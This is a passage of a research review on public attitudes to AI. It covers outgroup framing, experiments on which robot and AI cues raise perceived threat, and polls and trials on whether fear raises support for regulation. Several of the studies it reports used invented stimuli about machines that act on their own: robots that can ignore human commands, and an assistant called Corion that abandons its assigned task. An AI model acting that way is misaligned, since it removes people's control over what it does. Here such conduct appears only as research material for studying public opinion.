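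Mediation analysis, which Zhou and colleagues used in their study of medical AI, estimates how much of an effect passes through a particular feeling or belief. It has a similar weakness. Suppose an outgroup text raises both perceived threat and support for a ban. The text may also have made people angry, and anger may have raised both. The evidence that perceived threat increases support would be more convincing if other ways of raising it, such as a report of an accident, had the same effect.

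### From a survey to the public

Participants may guess what researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. This is called a demand effect, and it seems a serious risk when a text says that the machines are coming for us. But in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants, and telling some of them what the researchers intended did not change the treatment effects.

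The possibility that the effect fades is harder to dismiss, because Hou and colleagues measured opinions in the same session as the reading. Only a follow-up survey can show whether an effect lasts. Repeated exposure could also have effects that a single reading doesn't.

An outgroup message that works in a survey, where everyone gets it, might do little to national opinion because most people may never see it. Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, compared survey experiments on Medicare and immigration with real government announcements on the same topics. The experiments changed attitudes, but the announcements had a discernible effect only among people who were exposed to them.

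Hou and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and its users are not typical of the population in age or education. Some people on such sites also answer carelessly, which adds noise and makes small effects harder to detect. Silva Luna and colleagues had planned to exclude anyone who gave the same answer throughout more than one block of questions, but they raised the limit to five blocks after finding that the original rule would remove about three quarters of their respondents.

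### Trials that come close

Nobody appears to have run the full crossed design on AI policy, but some experiments contain parts of it. In *Social identity in trusting artificial intelligence agents*, Sun, Xu and Xu (2024) ran two trust games with 160 people each, one in China and one in the United States. Participants trusted an AI more when it belonged to their ingroup, and also when it was humanlike. So people can see some AI systems as "us" and others as "them", at least in a game.

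*An Identity Approach to Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Shan and Yang, 2026) describes a registered trial that varies both whether workers are human or AI and whether they belong to the participant's ingroup or outgroup. Participants act as employers and divide tasks between two workers. One is always a human from their own group, while the other may be a human or an AI from either group. Each participant makes 22 decisions for each of the four pairings. The workers' productivity varies, so the researchers can calculate how much money people give up to favour one of them.

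The plan has two studies of 300 people each. One uses Democrats and Republicans, with AI models that lean towards one party or the other. The other uses people who prefer paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky, as in Tajfel's experiments, and sorts AI models by the paintings they choose.

The trial can separate dislike of machines from dislike of the other side. Employers who avoid even an AI from their own party are reacting to the machine, while those who avoid only the other party's AI are showing ordinary partisanship. But the outgroup here is a rival party or the admirers of another painter, not AI as a whole. The trial also doesn't vary danger or include questions about policy. Chen and colleagues scheduled the sessions for January 2026 and the trial's end for 31 December, and had reported no results by early December.

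Another trial varies the ingroup rather than the outgroup. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, Wang (2026) asks people to reflect on their economic identity, their cultural identity or neither, then measures their opinions on AI and their donations.

The trial that comes closest to holding danger constant is *AI versus Human Sources of Earnings Risk and Perceived Economic Well-Being* (You, 2026), which runs until May 2027. It plans to have 645 working Americans imagine a 50% chance of losing some of their tasks and, with them, 40% of their earnings. The tasks go to either an AI system or another person, and the scenarios are otherwise identical. The trial mainly measures satisfaction with personal finances, but it also covers financial threat and policy preferences. It can detect an effect of about d = 0.22. If people feel worse about losing work to an AI than to a person,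 the size of the loss can't be the reason. However, the scenario presents the AI only as a replacement worker, not as an outgroup.

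## Do people see AI as an outgroup, and what makes it seem threatening?

Outgroup framing relies on people being willing to see all humans as one group and machines as another. Researchers have tested this mainly with robots, by putting them in teams with people or by telling people that a human face belongs to a robot. Neither method shows whether people would see machines as an outgroup entirely unprompted, because the researcher tells them who is on which team or which face belongs to a robot. But the experiments do show that people can quite easily change who they see as part of their own group.

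### Robots as teammates

In *Our Robots, Our Team*, Fraune (2020) had 81 students at New Mexico State University play a price-guessing game in teams of two humans and two robots. Both students and robots wore armbands in their team's colour. After each round, a member of the winning team gave all eight players a blast of noise. The blasts supposedly ranged from 80 to 135 decibels, and each volume could go to only one player, so some players had to get louder blasts than others. Fraune told the students that robots found the noise about as unpleasant as humans did. In fact, a computer made up the other players' answers, and nobody heard anything above 100 decibels.

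The students favoured their own team over the other team, and humans over robots. But the team mattered more, and they treated robots on their own team better than humans on the other team. In earlier versions of the game, people gave painful blasts to human opponents to spare their robot teammates, even though the robots were less than a foot tall and looked like upside-down cups with eyes.

The students still preferred their human teammates to their robot ones. Some teams had Nao robots, which have a head, arms and legs and spoke English. Other teams had round robots on wheels that only beeped. The students' responses to the Nao robots were closer to their responses to humans.

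People may also count a robot as one of "us" because of who made it. In *The black sheep effect*, Steain, Stanton and Stevens (2019) introduced psychology students at Western Sydney University to two identical robots. They said that psychologists at the students' own university had designed one robot's algorithm and engineers in Cape Town had designed the other's. The robots then gave advice in a game where the students had to find an object under one of three shuffled cups. In the first experiment, 18 students favoured the psychologists' robot. In the second, 72 students judged a disagreeable robot more harshly if it came from their own group, much as people can be harder on a disloyal friend than on a disloyal stranger.

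Eighteen students is a very small sample, but the trust games by Sun and colleagues support the same conclusion. So the division between humans and machines competes with others, such as those between teams, universities and countries. An Australian who reads about "American AI" may react to the nationality more than to the AI.

These games are weaker evidence of how people behave when nobody has assigned them to a team, because the researchers gave out the labels. Tajfel's experiments had already shown that people will favour a group on almost any basis. The new finding is that this favouritism can benefit a machine at a human's expense.

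### The same face, described as a robot

People treat humans and robots as separate groups when no teams are involved. *Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) reports six experiments on how people would treat robots that were indistinguishable from humans. Speciesism means giving a being less moral worth because of its species, and usually refers to how humans treat animals.

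In one experiment, 301 people saw a picture of a worker in a pharmacy. One group saw a woman and was told she was human, a second saw the same woman but was told she was an advanced robot, and a third saw Erica, a real robot that nobody would mistake for a person. On a scale from 0 to 10, people's comfort with shopping there averaged 9.11 for the human, 5.35 for the woman described as a robot and 3.92 for Erica. Ratings of whether the worker had consciousness and a soul differed even more, at 8.60 for the human, 1.68 for the woman described as a robot and 0.90 for Erica.

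People rated robots lower than humans even when told that the robots were just like humans. In another experiment, 201 people rated a worker in a health shop, and those in the robot group read that such robots would be "completely indistinguishable from humans in every way". The robot still averaged only 1.72 for consciousness, a soul, empathy and the ability to experience meaning, compared with 7.01 for the human. People interviewed beforehand often gave biology as the reason, saying that being a living organism has value in itself.

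Letting people find out late didn't help, either. Some participants first rated a worker they believed to be human, then learned that it was a robot and rated it again. Their second ratings were about as low as those of people who had known from the start.

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people deny robots these capacities partly because they want to favour their own species. But people may also doubt that robots have these capacities for reasons other than prejudice. A robot could hold a perfect conversation without feeling anything, and philosophers disagree about whether a machine could be conscious at all.

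One of the experiments addresses this objection by varying the robots' purpose. After excluding people who misunderstood the scenario, it had 519 participants. All of them watched a video of a supposed robot and read that it was physically and mentally indistinguishable from a human. One group read nothing more, another read that the robots wear out with age, and a third read that they work in radioactive mines, where the radiation eventually kills them. The third group rated the robots' ability to comprehend harm at 40 out of 100, compared with 47 in the first group and 49 in the second. Its moral concern for the robots was also lower, at 35 compared with 51 in the first group and 49 in the second.

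People similarly credit animals with less capacity to suffer when they think of them as food. The mining result is better evidence of a motive than the pharmacy result, because philosophical doubt about machine consciousness shouldn't depend on where the machine works. It isn't conclusive, since some readers may have assumed that engineers wouldn't give a mining robot much understanding of harm.

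Even if people deny robots a mind out of prejudice, that attitude differs from the one in outgroup framing, which presents AI as a rival that has goals and might win. The participants mostly treated robots as lesser beings that could be used, which is closer to contempt than to fear.

### Whether contact softens attitudes

Friendly contact between human groups usually reduces prejudice, and it seems to reduce prejudice against robots too. At a university in Istanbul, 52 students each sat opposite a humanoid robot, and the two took turns asking each other five questions designed to be increasingly personal. A researcher in another room controlled the robot, whose answers were scripted. Afterwards, the students had more positive attitudes towards social robots than 51 others who hadn't met the robot.

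A second experiment, with 148 people from outside the university, added a group who sat in the same room as the robot but didn't talk to it. Talking to the robot increased trust in robots compared with both sharing a room with it and not meeting it, and people with more trust also felt more sympathy and had more positive attitudes. In surveys of 27 countries, negative attitudes towards robots increased between 2012 and 2017, so people don't necessarily like robots more as they become more common.

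Both Istanbul experiments measured attitudes straight after the conversation, so they can't show how long the effect lasts. They also measured attitudes to social robots, not to AI policy. People might enjoy talking to Doğa and still be alarmed by a system that could do their own job.

### Robots that can ignore orders

The main experiments on what makes machines seem threatening date from 2016 and 2017, before chatbots were common. Most participants probably knew robots only from films and the news. The researchers measured realistic threat and identity threat, their term for the part of symbolic threat that concerns human identity and distinctiveness.

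*Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017) tested the effect of robots' autonomy. People in the United States watched a video of robots performing various tasks. One group learned that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, while the other learned that they could only follow commands.

People who saw the supposedly autonomous robots perceived more of both kinds of threat from robots in general. They also had more negative attitudes towards robots and opposed robotics research more strongly. Both threats statistically helped explain these reactions, although realistic threat was often the stronger of the two.

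After seeing a few robots in a video, people in this experiment judged robots in general, not just the ones they saw. An outgroup message relies on the same generalization, because the speaker wants listeners to blame or fear a whole class of machines.

However, the robots in the more threatening version could both act on their own and refuse orders. A machine can do the first without the second, as when a robot vacuum cleaner plans its own route but stops when its owner presses a button. The experiment therefore can't show whether autonomy would worry people if humans stayed in charge, and its results may have more to do with loss of control than with autonomy. Later experiments in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* compared autonomy with the capacity to feel and found that autonomy raised perceived threat more.

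Support for robotics research is also an imperfect measure of support for safety policy. Someone can oppose the research because robots seem dangerous, but engineers also use research to make robots safer. People who turned against the research might or might not support mandatory testing.

### Human looks combined with superior skill

*The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people feel more threatened by a robot that looks human, by one that outperforms humans, or only by one that does both. The researchers recruited 331 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept the 311 who finished and took long enough to have watched the study's video.

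The four-minute video looked like a documentary and showed robots cleaning, driving and looking after elderly people. It included a one-minute interview with a robot. Half the participants saw an android called Geminoid HI-2, built as a copy of its human engineer with hair, skin and clothes. The other half saw a Nao, which has a human shape but is obviously a machine. Both robots had the same voice and talked about weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving. In one version, the robot and the narrator said the new robots could outperform humans at these tasks. In the other, they said only that the robots could do them.

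Participants then rated statements about robots in general, such as "In the long run, robots pose a direct threat to human safety and wellbeing". They also read about a US government robotics programme and said how much they supported it and spending taxpayers' money on robotics research.

| Robot | What viewers heard about its skill | Realistic threat (1–7) | Identity threat (1–7) | Support for research (1–10) |
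|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android | Outperforms humans | 4.88 | 4.56 | 5.12 |
| Android | Can do the tasks | 4.33 | 3.87 | 5.94 |
| Nao | Outperforms humans | 4.25 | 3.65 | 5.85 |
| Nao | Can do the tasks | 4.49 | 3.74 | 5.21 |

The android was more threatening than the Nao only when the robots were said to outperform humans. In that case, realistic threat was higher for the android by a Cohen's d of about 0.5 and identity threat by about 0.6. Support for robotics research was also lower by about 0.3, a difference that was only just significant. Saying that the Nao outperformed humans had no significant effect on either threat.

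Irene Tracey's reply to Harari that people are used to machines that outdo them seems right for a robot that is clearly a machine. But in these results, the same claims about chess and tennis were more threatening when they came from something that looked like a man.

Yogeeswaran and colleagues suggest two reasons but tested neither. Films may have taught people to expect androids to turn on humans, and if an android outperforms people, neither looks nor ability sets humans apart. The study also used only one android and one Nao robot, which may have differed in how friendly or repulsive they seemed, so human likeness may not be the only cause. In a pilot study with 85 people, the android scored 5.10 out of 7 for looking human and the Nao 4.05, a smaller difference than the descriptions suggest.

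### Machines that blur the line

A robot that looks human may be unsettling because it could pass for one of us. People like their own groups to be distinct, and they often react badly to outsiders who claim to belong. Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016), in *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, mentioned research in which gay participants felt that a straight person who claimed to be gay blurred the boundaries of their group. Ferrari and her colleagues predicted that androids would provoke a similar reaction.

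In their first study, 182 Italians each saw photographs of one type of robot. Some saw mechanical robots, including one shaped like a snake, some saw humanoids with visible machinery, and others saw androids built to look like real people. Participants then rated their agreement with four statements from 1 to 7, including that the robot seemed "to lessen the value of human existence" and that it would soon control humans. The average was 2.19 for mechanical robots, 2.62 for humanoids and 3.23 for androids. A 4 meant neither agreeing nor disagreeing, so on average people disagreed with these statements even about androids.

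In the second study, 51 psychology students, nearly all women, rated all three types and said how much each one blurred the boundary between humans and machines.

| Type of robot | Blurs the boundary (1–7) | Damages humans and their identity (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 1.73 | 2.78 |
| Humanoid | 2.72 | 3.08 |
| Android | 4.47 | 4.16 |

The blurred boundary statistically accounted for part of the extra damage that students expected from androids. But the damage score mixes realistic threats, such as robots being used for evil, with symbolic ones, such as a loss of human value. Ferrari and colleagues acknowledge this and report a similar pattern for each statement in the score, so the study doesn't show that human likeness affects only one kind of threat.

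Androids may also seem worse in photographs than in person. Ferrari and colleagues cite a study in which 24 people met a Geminoid android, and 45 of their 70 comments included something positive.

These results seem to conflict with the American experiment, where an android without superior skill was no more threatening than a Nao. The results probably differ because the Italian participants judged the robots in the pictures, whereas the Americans judged robots in general. People can find an android creepy without becoming more worried about robots in general, and the general judgement matters more for outgroup framing.

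Müller, Gao and colleagues (2021) repeated the photograph study in *I, Robot* with three groups of students (55, 60 and 67 people). Humanlike looks again blurred the boundary between humans and machines, and this was linked to greater perceived damage. They also asked whether the robots seemed to have a mind, but the answers mostly did not explain why androids blurred the boundary. In one group, though, students who thought that mechanical robots could feel also expected those robots to do more damage, with a correlation of 0.49. The correlation for androids was only 0.17, too weak to distinguish from zero. Chatbots are more like the mechanical robots, because they have no human body but can seem to have a mind.

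De Freitas and colleagues tested more directly whether believing that robots could be conscious makes them seem more threatening. They showed 200 people a video of a professor arguing either that robots could be conscious or that they couldn't, then asked them to write down why the argument was probably true. Everyone then saw a picture of the robot Erica. On a scale from 0 to 10, people who had heard the case for conscious robots rated robots like Erica 5.06 for blurring the line between humans and machines, compared with 4.08 in the other group. They did not rate the threat to jobs and safety any higher.

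They were also more comfortable with robots. Their willingness to eat in a restaurant with robot staff averaged 5.19, against 3.71 for people who had heard robots couldn't be conscious. This fits poorly with a simple version of intergroup threat theory, in which more perceived threat means more hostility. Believing a robot has a mind may make it seem both a greater challenge to human uniqueness and better company, and the second effect can outweigh the first.

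### When the label "AI" is enough

Generative AI has no face or body to blur the line between humans and machines, but it produces things that people used to regard as human work. Gabbiadini, Manfredi and colleagues (2026), in *When the Source Is Artificial*, tested reactions to AI-generated video at the University of Milano-Bicocca by showing 138 participants a nine-second clip of a basketball going into a hoop.

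Some participants saw a flawless clip and were told that OpenAI's video generator, Sora, had made it. Others saw the same clip but were told that a professional had made it. Two other groups saw faulty clips. In the clip attributed to AI, the ball passed impossibly through the rim, while the clip attributed to a human was pixelated and shaky. Everyone then answered the threat questions from the American robot study, with "AI" in place of "robots".

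People who thought AI had made the clip scored higher on identity threat than people who thought a human had made it (4.20 against 3.53 on a 7-point scale, d just under 0.5). The two groups did not differ significantly in realistic threat, intentions to use AI, or intergroup anxiety, which is unease about dealing with members of an outgroup. Silly mistakes in the clip made no clear difference, so they didn't seem to reassure people about AI.

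The AI label also increased negative feelings, from 1.88 to 2.65 out of 7. But the score counted a lack of joy or happiness as negative, so some of this increase may be disappointment rather than fear. People with more negative feelings reported more intergroup anxiety, and those with more anxiety were less willing to use AI. Gabbiadini and colleagues suggest that the label may lead people to avoid AI by increasing these feelings and this anxiety. However, they measured these reactions at the same time, so they can't tell which came first, and the label didn't reduce willingness to use AI overall.

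The identity result has two weaknesses. The researchers removed 37 people who gave the wrong answer about who had made the clip, and those who remained may have been unusually attentive to the label. The two kinds of threat were also highly correlated (0.80), so it would be surprising if the label affected only one. With roughly 70 people per label, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about d = 0.48, and could easily have missed a smaller rise in realistic threat.

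The study adds that a nine-second clip and the word "AI" may be enough to make people worry about human distinctiveness, even without a human face or a claim to superior skill. It doesn't establish whether people thought of AI as a group. Gabbiadini and colleagues doubt that people do this spontaneously, because AI has no shared history or collective identity. They suggest that the unease may come from uncertainty about what kind of thing AI is.

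### Which cues raise which threat

The table compares the experiments that measured the two kinds of threat separately. "No clear change" means any difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

| What people learned or saw | Realistic threat | Identity threat | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots act on their own and can ignore orders | Rose | Rose | Złotowski and colleagues |
| A humanlike robot outperforms humans | Rose | Rose | Yogeeswaran and colleagues |
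| An obvious machine outperforms humans | No clear change | No clear change | Yogeeswaran and colleagues |
| A robot looks human, with no claim of superior skill | No clear change | No clear change | Yogeeswaran and colleagues |
| Robots could be conscious | No clear change | Rose | De Freitas and colleagues |
| AI made a video | No clear change | Rose | Gabbiadini and colleagues |

Realistic threat and identity threat both seem to rise when people learn that machines could defy or replace them. Identity threat can also rise when a machine just has something that people thought of as human, such as a mind or the ability to make a film. But each row rests on one experiment, and four of the rows concern robots that people saw before they had ever used a chatbot.

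None of these experiments varied whether a text called machines "them". The team games used explicit group labels, but they had robots on both sides, or two robots with different makers, and never set humans against machines. Yogeeswaran and colleagues describe robots as a possible "non-living outgroup" in their theory, but their documentary presented robots as a new technology.

The closest thing to outgroup language is in the questionnaires. A statement that robots threaten "human safety and wellbeing" sets humans against robots, and the researchers adapted such statements from studies of ethnic and national groups. Every participant read these statements, including those in the comparison groups, so they can't explain the differences between groups. But they may have led people to see robots as an opposing group just before answering, in which case an outgroup message would have less additional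 effect.

An outgroup message such as "They will slip out of our control" also implies that machines can ignore orders, and that information alone raised both kinds of perceived threat. A message without the outgroup framing, such as "This software will slip out of our control", might raise them nearly as much.

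## Does a stronger sense of threat raise support for AI policy?

Telling people that machines can ignore orders makes the machines seem more threatening, but this helps campaigners for safety policy only if people who feel threatened also back particular rules. In surveys, people who worry more about AI are usually keener to regulate it, but texts that make people more worried in experiments have had smaller and less reliable effects on the rules they want than the surveys would suggest.

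### What Americans wanted in late 2026

By autumn 2026, most Americans were worried about AI and wanted rules for it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in October that 66% wanted more regulation of AI, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less.

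Support depends heavily on the proposed measure. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91% thought it important for the United States to establish "guardrails", a term that doesn't specify any particular policy. But only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. At least 43% of adults must therefore have been concerned about human survival without wanting companies to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summarized another September poll similarly, saying that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

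The wording of a question also affects poll results. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five American surveys with random samples, leaving out polls that people sign themselves up for because these can be badly biased. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, 37% chose it, while 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm, 55% said harm and 34% said good. The negative share was similar in both surveys, but the positive share was almost four times as large in Quinnipiac's. All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones, so the direction of opinion is much more certain than any single percentage.

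Fear can't be the only reason people want AI regulated. Navigator found that 57% of people who love AI and 62% of frequent users want more regulation.

In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. A message that casts AI as an outgroup would have to convince the majority that AI itself is the main adversary, or persuade them to support rules against a danger they consider secondary.

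### People who see more risk

The link between worry and regulation also appears outside the United States. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. People rated AI from 1 (always an opportunity) to 7 (always a risk), then rated how far they agreed that it requires regulation, also from 1 to 7. Average agreement was 5.28.

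People on the risk side of the first scale scored 0.63 points higher on regulation than people on the opportunity side, after adjustment for country, age, education, income, political views and several other characteristics. This gap is about 0.4 standard deviations (SD = 1.63), which is between a small and a medium difference.

However, support didn't rise steadily with perceived risk. People who chose the exact middle of the risk scale scored 0.21 points lower on support for regulation than those who saw AI as an opportunity. Some people in the middle group may simply have ticked the middle box on both questions. People with a definite opinion about AI, even a favourable one, may also have thought more about the need for rules.

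In an experiment within the survey, each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied at random in three ways: whether they aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. Aiming at safety rather than innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points. The other two features each made a difference of about three points. People who saw AI as a risk favoured safety more strongly than others.

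Lundgren and Tallberg describe perceived risk as part of an "important mechanism" behind these preferences, which goes further than their evidence. They randomly varied the proposals but not how risky people thought AI was, so the link between perceived risk and support for regulation is only a correlation.

### An assistant called Corion

Four experiments in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* tested whether changing people's sense of threat also changes their views on policy. The participants, 2,702 American adults, read about Corion, an invented "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and looks up information. The researchers described Corion as autonomous, sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither.

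The descriptions came with a short story about a cool breeze. The autonomous Corion switched itself on when the room got cooler, then decided to stop doing maths and read about wind and heat instead. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed content for a long time. The non-autonomous Corion stayed off until somebody turned it on, and the non-sentient Corion felt nothing.

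Participants then rated statements about robots and AIs in general on a scale from 1 to 7. Three statements measured perceived harm, including one that AIs "may be harmful to future generations of people". Three others measured support for banning advanced kinds of AI, including "a global ban on the development of AI-enhanced humans" and a ban on developing sentient AI.

The table shows the effects as Cohen's d. For Experiments 3 and 4, these are calculated from the published test results.

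| Experiment | People | Quality added to Corion | Perceived harm | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Autonomy | Rose by 0.28 | No clear change |
| 2 | 256 | Sentience | Rose by 0.32 | Rose by 0.30 |
| 3 | 741 | Autonomy | Rose by 0.24 | No clear change |
| 3 | 741 | Sentience | No clear change | Fell by 0.15 |
| 4 | 1,451 | Autonomy | Rose by 0.11 | No clear change |
| 4 | 1,451 | Sentience | No clear change | No clear change |

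Autonomy raised perceived harm every time the researchers tested it, but it never raised support for bans. In all four experiments, people who perceived more harm were more likely to support bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. Those correlations alone would suggest that autonomy raises support for bans too.

Sentience raised support for bans in Experiment 2 but lowered it in Experiment 3. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT, which had appeared by the time of Experiment 3, may have changed how people thought about AI. They also suggest that Experiment 3 may have confused people by explicitly separating autonomy from sentience, since some assume that a machine with feelings must also have a will of its own. Experiment 4, which removed the labels and had about twice as many participants, found no effect. Both earlier results were modest, so chance could also explain them.

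Both descriptions also made people more willing to give AI moral consideration, for example by agreeing that AIs deserve respect. In Experiment 4, describing AI as autonomous raised agreement with such statements (d ≈ 0.24), an effect more than twice as large as its effect on perceived harm.

The story may have encouraged this sympathy. In the first two experiments, everyone also read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime when its colleagues could stop. Readers who felt both alarmed by Corion and sorry for it may have had mixed feelings about a ban. An outgroup message would present AI as a rival rather than a mistreated colleague, with the aim of causing alarm without pity. Sympathy for Corion might help explain why these results differ from those of Złotowski and colleagues, who found more opposition to robotics research when robots could ignore orders.

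### What the null result can rule out

Experiment 4 gives the most precise estimate of how autonomy affects support for bans. It compared 726 people who read about an autonomous Corion with 725 who didn't, and the estimated effect was almost exactly zero. The standard error of d is roughly √(1/726 + 1/725), or 0.0525, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.1. Even an effect of 0.2, which is conventionally considered small, is therefore very unlikely.

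But we should expect an effect smaller than 0.1 even if perceived harm does drive support for bans. Autonomy raised perceived harm by only 0.11 standard deviations in this experiment, and the correlation between perceived harm and support for bans was 0.58. If that correlation came entirely from perceived harm causing support, autonomy would raise support by 0.11 × 0.58, or about 0.06 standard deviations. That effect is well within the interval, and detecting it reliably would take more than 4,000 people per group.

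The same calculation for Experiment 1 predicts a rise of 0.28 × 0.51, or 0.14. The estimated rise was close to that, at 0.12, but with only 254 people it was also compatible with no effect.

In the Corion experiments, describing one assistant as autonomous made AI seem only slightly more harmful, and this small change had no detectable effect on support for bans. The experiments therefore don't rule out that perceived threat influences policy support. The small effect on perceived harm, which shrank with each successive experiment, may matter more to campaigners, because a message that barely increases people's sense of threat can't change their policy views much by making AI seem more threatening.

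The policy questions were also narrow. None covered testing, licensing or incident reporting, which make up most of what safety campaigners want. Someone worried by an autonomous assistant might want it inspected without wanting a ban.

### Pictures of killer robots and longer warnings

A more alarming text or picture might raise the sense of threat further than Corion did. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested pictures of film villains on a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Some people saw a robot from *The Terminator*, the logo of Skynet (the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the same films) and Ultron, a robot villain from the Marvel films. Others saw the virtual assistants Alexa and Siri, two friendly-looking personal robots or no pictures.

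In a second random assignment, people read a warning about AI, a positive text about it, both or neither. The warning said that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". The positive text said that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. Everyone then answered questions about developing AI, funding research on it and banning it altogether. The researchers averaged the answers into a score from 0 (least supportive of AI) to 4 (most supportive).

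The warning made no clear difference compared with no text, but people who read it were less supportive of AI than people who read about its benefits (d = 0.17). The pictures made a clear difference only in combination with text. Average support was lowest (2.22) among people who saw the film villains and read the warning, and highest (2.70) among people who saw Alexa and Siri and read about the benefits.

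This experiment comes closer to outgroup framing than most, because the *Terminator* films are about a war between humans and machines. The result suggests that an image of the enemy needs accompanying text to connect it to real AI. But the text was a single sentence, and few people in 2020 had used a chatbot. The score also combined support for a ban with support for research funding, so we can't tell whether the villains increased support for a ban.

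Longer warnings have had larger effects. In May 2024, researchers gave Americans a mock news article of about 400 words on either the risks or the benefits of AI for jobs, health care, public safety and education. The risk article suggested, for instance, that students might never learn to write properly. A control group read only a short definition of AI. The final comparison included about 3,000 people.

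The risk article lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points on a 7-point scale, but raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by only 0.21 points. The benefits article raised support for developing AI without reducing people's wish for regulation. Attitudes to AI and to its regulation are therefore partly separate, and a warning can change support for developing AI far more than support for regulating it.

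The survey ended early for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. This removed impatient people only from the article groups, which weakens the comparison because patient people may have different views on regulation. The experiment also tested only a plain warning, so it can't show whether presenting AI as "them" would add anything.

### From an opinion to a signature

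In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They gave people the chance to sign a real petition because agreeing with a rule in a survey takes little effort, and politicians are more likely to notice people who act.

Some participants read a statement about AI and automation by a fictitious politician, and others read none. In the pessimistic version, the politician said the technology would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. A balanced version combined the two. Those who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, which required more attention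 than most people give real speeches.

Among people who read no statement, 64% thought politicians should intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points, persuading almost a fifth of those who would otherwise have said no. The balanced statement raised it by 4 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. This is good evidence that a warning can increase demand for government action, although the politician's promise to protect workers may also have contributed.

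The effect on specific policies was less clear. People could choose any number of nine measures, including a robot tax, stronger regulation of AI and social media, a minimum wage and workplace training. All three statements slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, by similar amounts. If fear drove this support, the optimistic statement shouldn't have increased support for regulating AI. Perhaps reading anything about AI makes people more likely to choose policies related to it. The robot tax was an exception, with more support after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one.

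Participants then chose one of three Change.org petitions, which were again optimistic, pessimistic and balanced, or declined to sign. In the group that saw no statement, 45% were willing to sign a petition. The pessimistic statement made no significant difference to willingness to sign, and it didn't increase support for the pessimistic petition. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered willingness to sign by 3 and 3.5 percentage points, respectively. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, therefore fits the results for the optimistic and balanced statements but not the pessimistic one.

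Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did so when they got a link at the end of the survey. Battiston and colleagues couldn't tell which statement the signers had read, so their result on petitions covers only intentions, and we don't know whether the pessimistic statement changed the number of actual signatures.

About two months later, 2,991 of the participants took a second survey. Differences between the groups were no longer detectable, either in the demand for intervention or in support for specific policies. But with roughly 750 people in each group, the follow-up had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The original effect was 6.7 points, so half of it could have remained without being detected. Major political events also took place in those two months, including Donald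 Trump's election and the fall of the German government.

Like the mock news articles, the statements were about a danger from technology and didn't present machines as a group with its own interests. The pessimistic one described a realistic threat to workers. An outgroup version might make people angrier and more willing to sign, but this experiment didn't test one.

### Why fear may not become policy support

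One possible reason is a ceiling effect, since 86% of Americans already want independent safety standards. Similarly, Battiston and colleagues found that the pessimistic statement made people more likely to mention job losses as a reason for or against intervention. This effect was mostly among those who had started out optimistic, because the pessimists already had job losses in mind.

A study of a public talk at Harvard in March 2026 shows how a ceiling effect can hide a change in views. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, summarised the case he makes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before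 and after the event.

The audience's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe rose from about 51% to 57%. People also agreed more strongly that reducing this risk should be a global priority. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%, while the share who agreed at all rose only from 93% to 96%.

The survey had no control group, so it can't show that the talk caused these changes. People who choose to attend an evening talk on this subject are unusual, only about half the audience answered both surveys, and some may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. People can also call something a global priority without supporting a particular rule. The figures are more useful for showing ceiling effects than as evidence that frightening talks persuade people.

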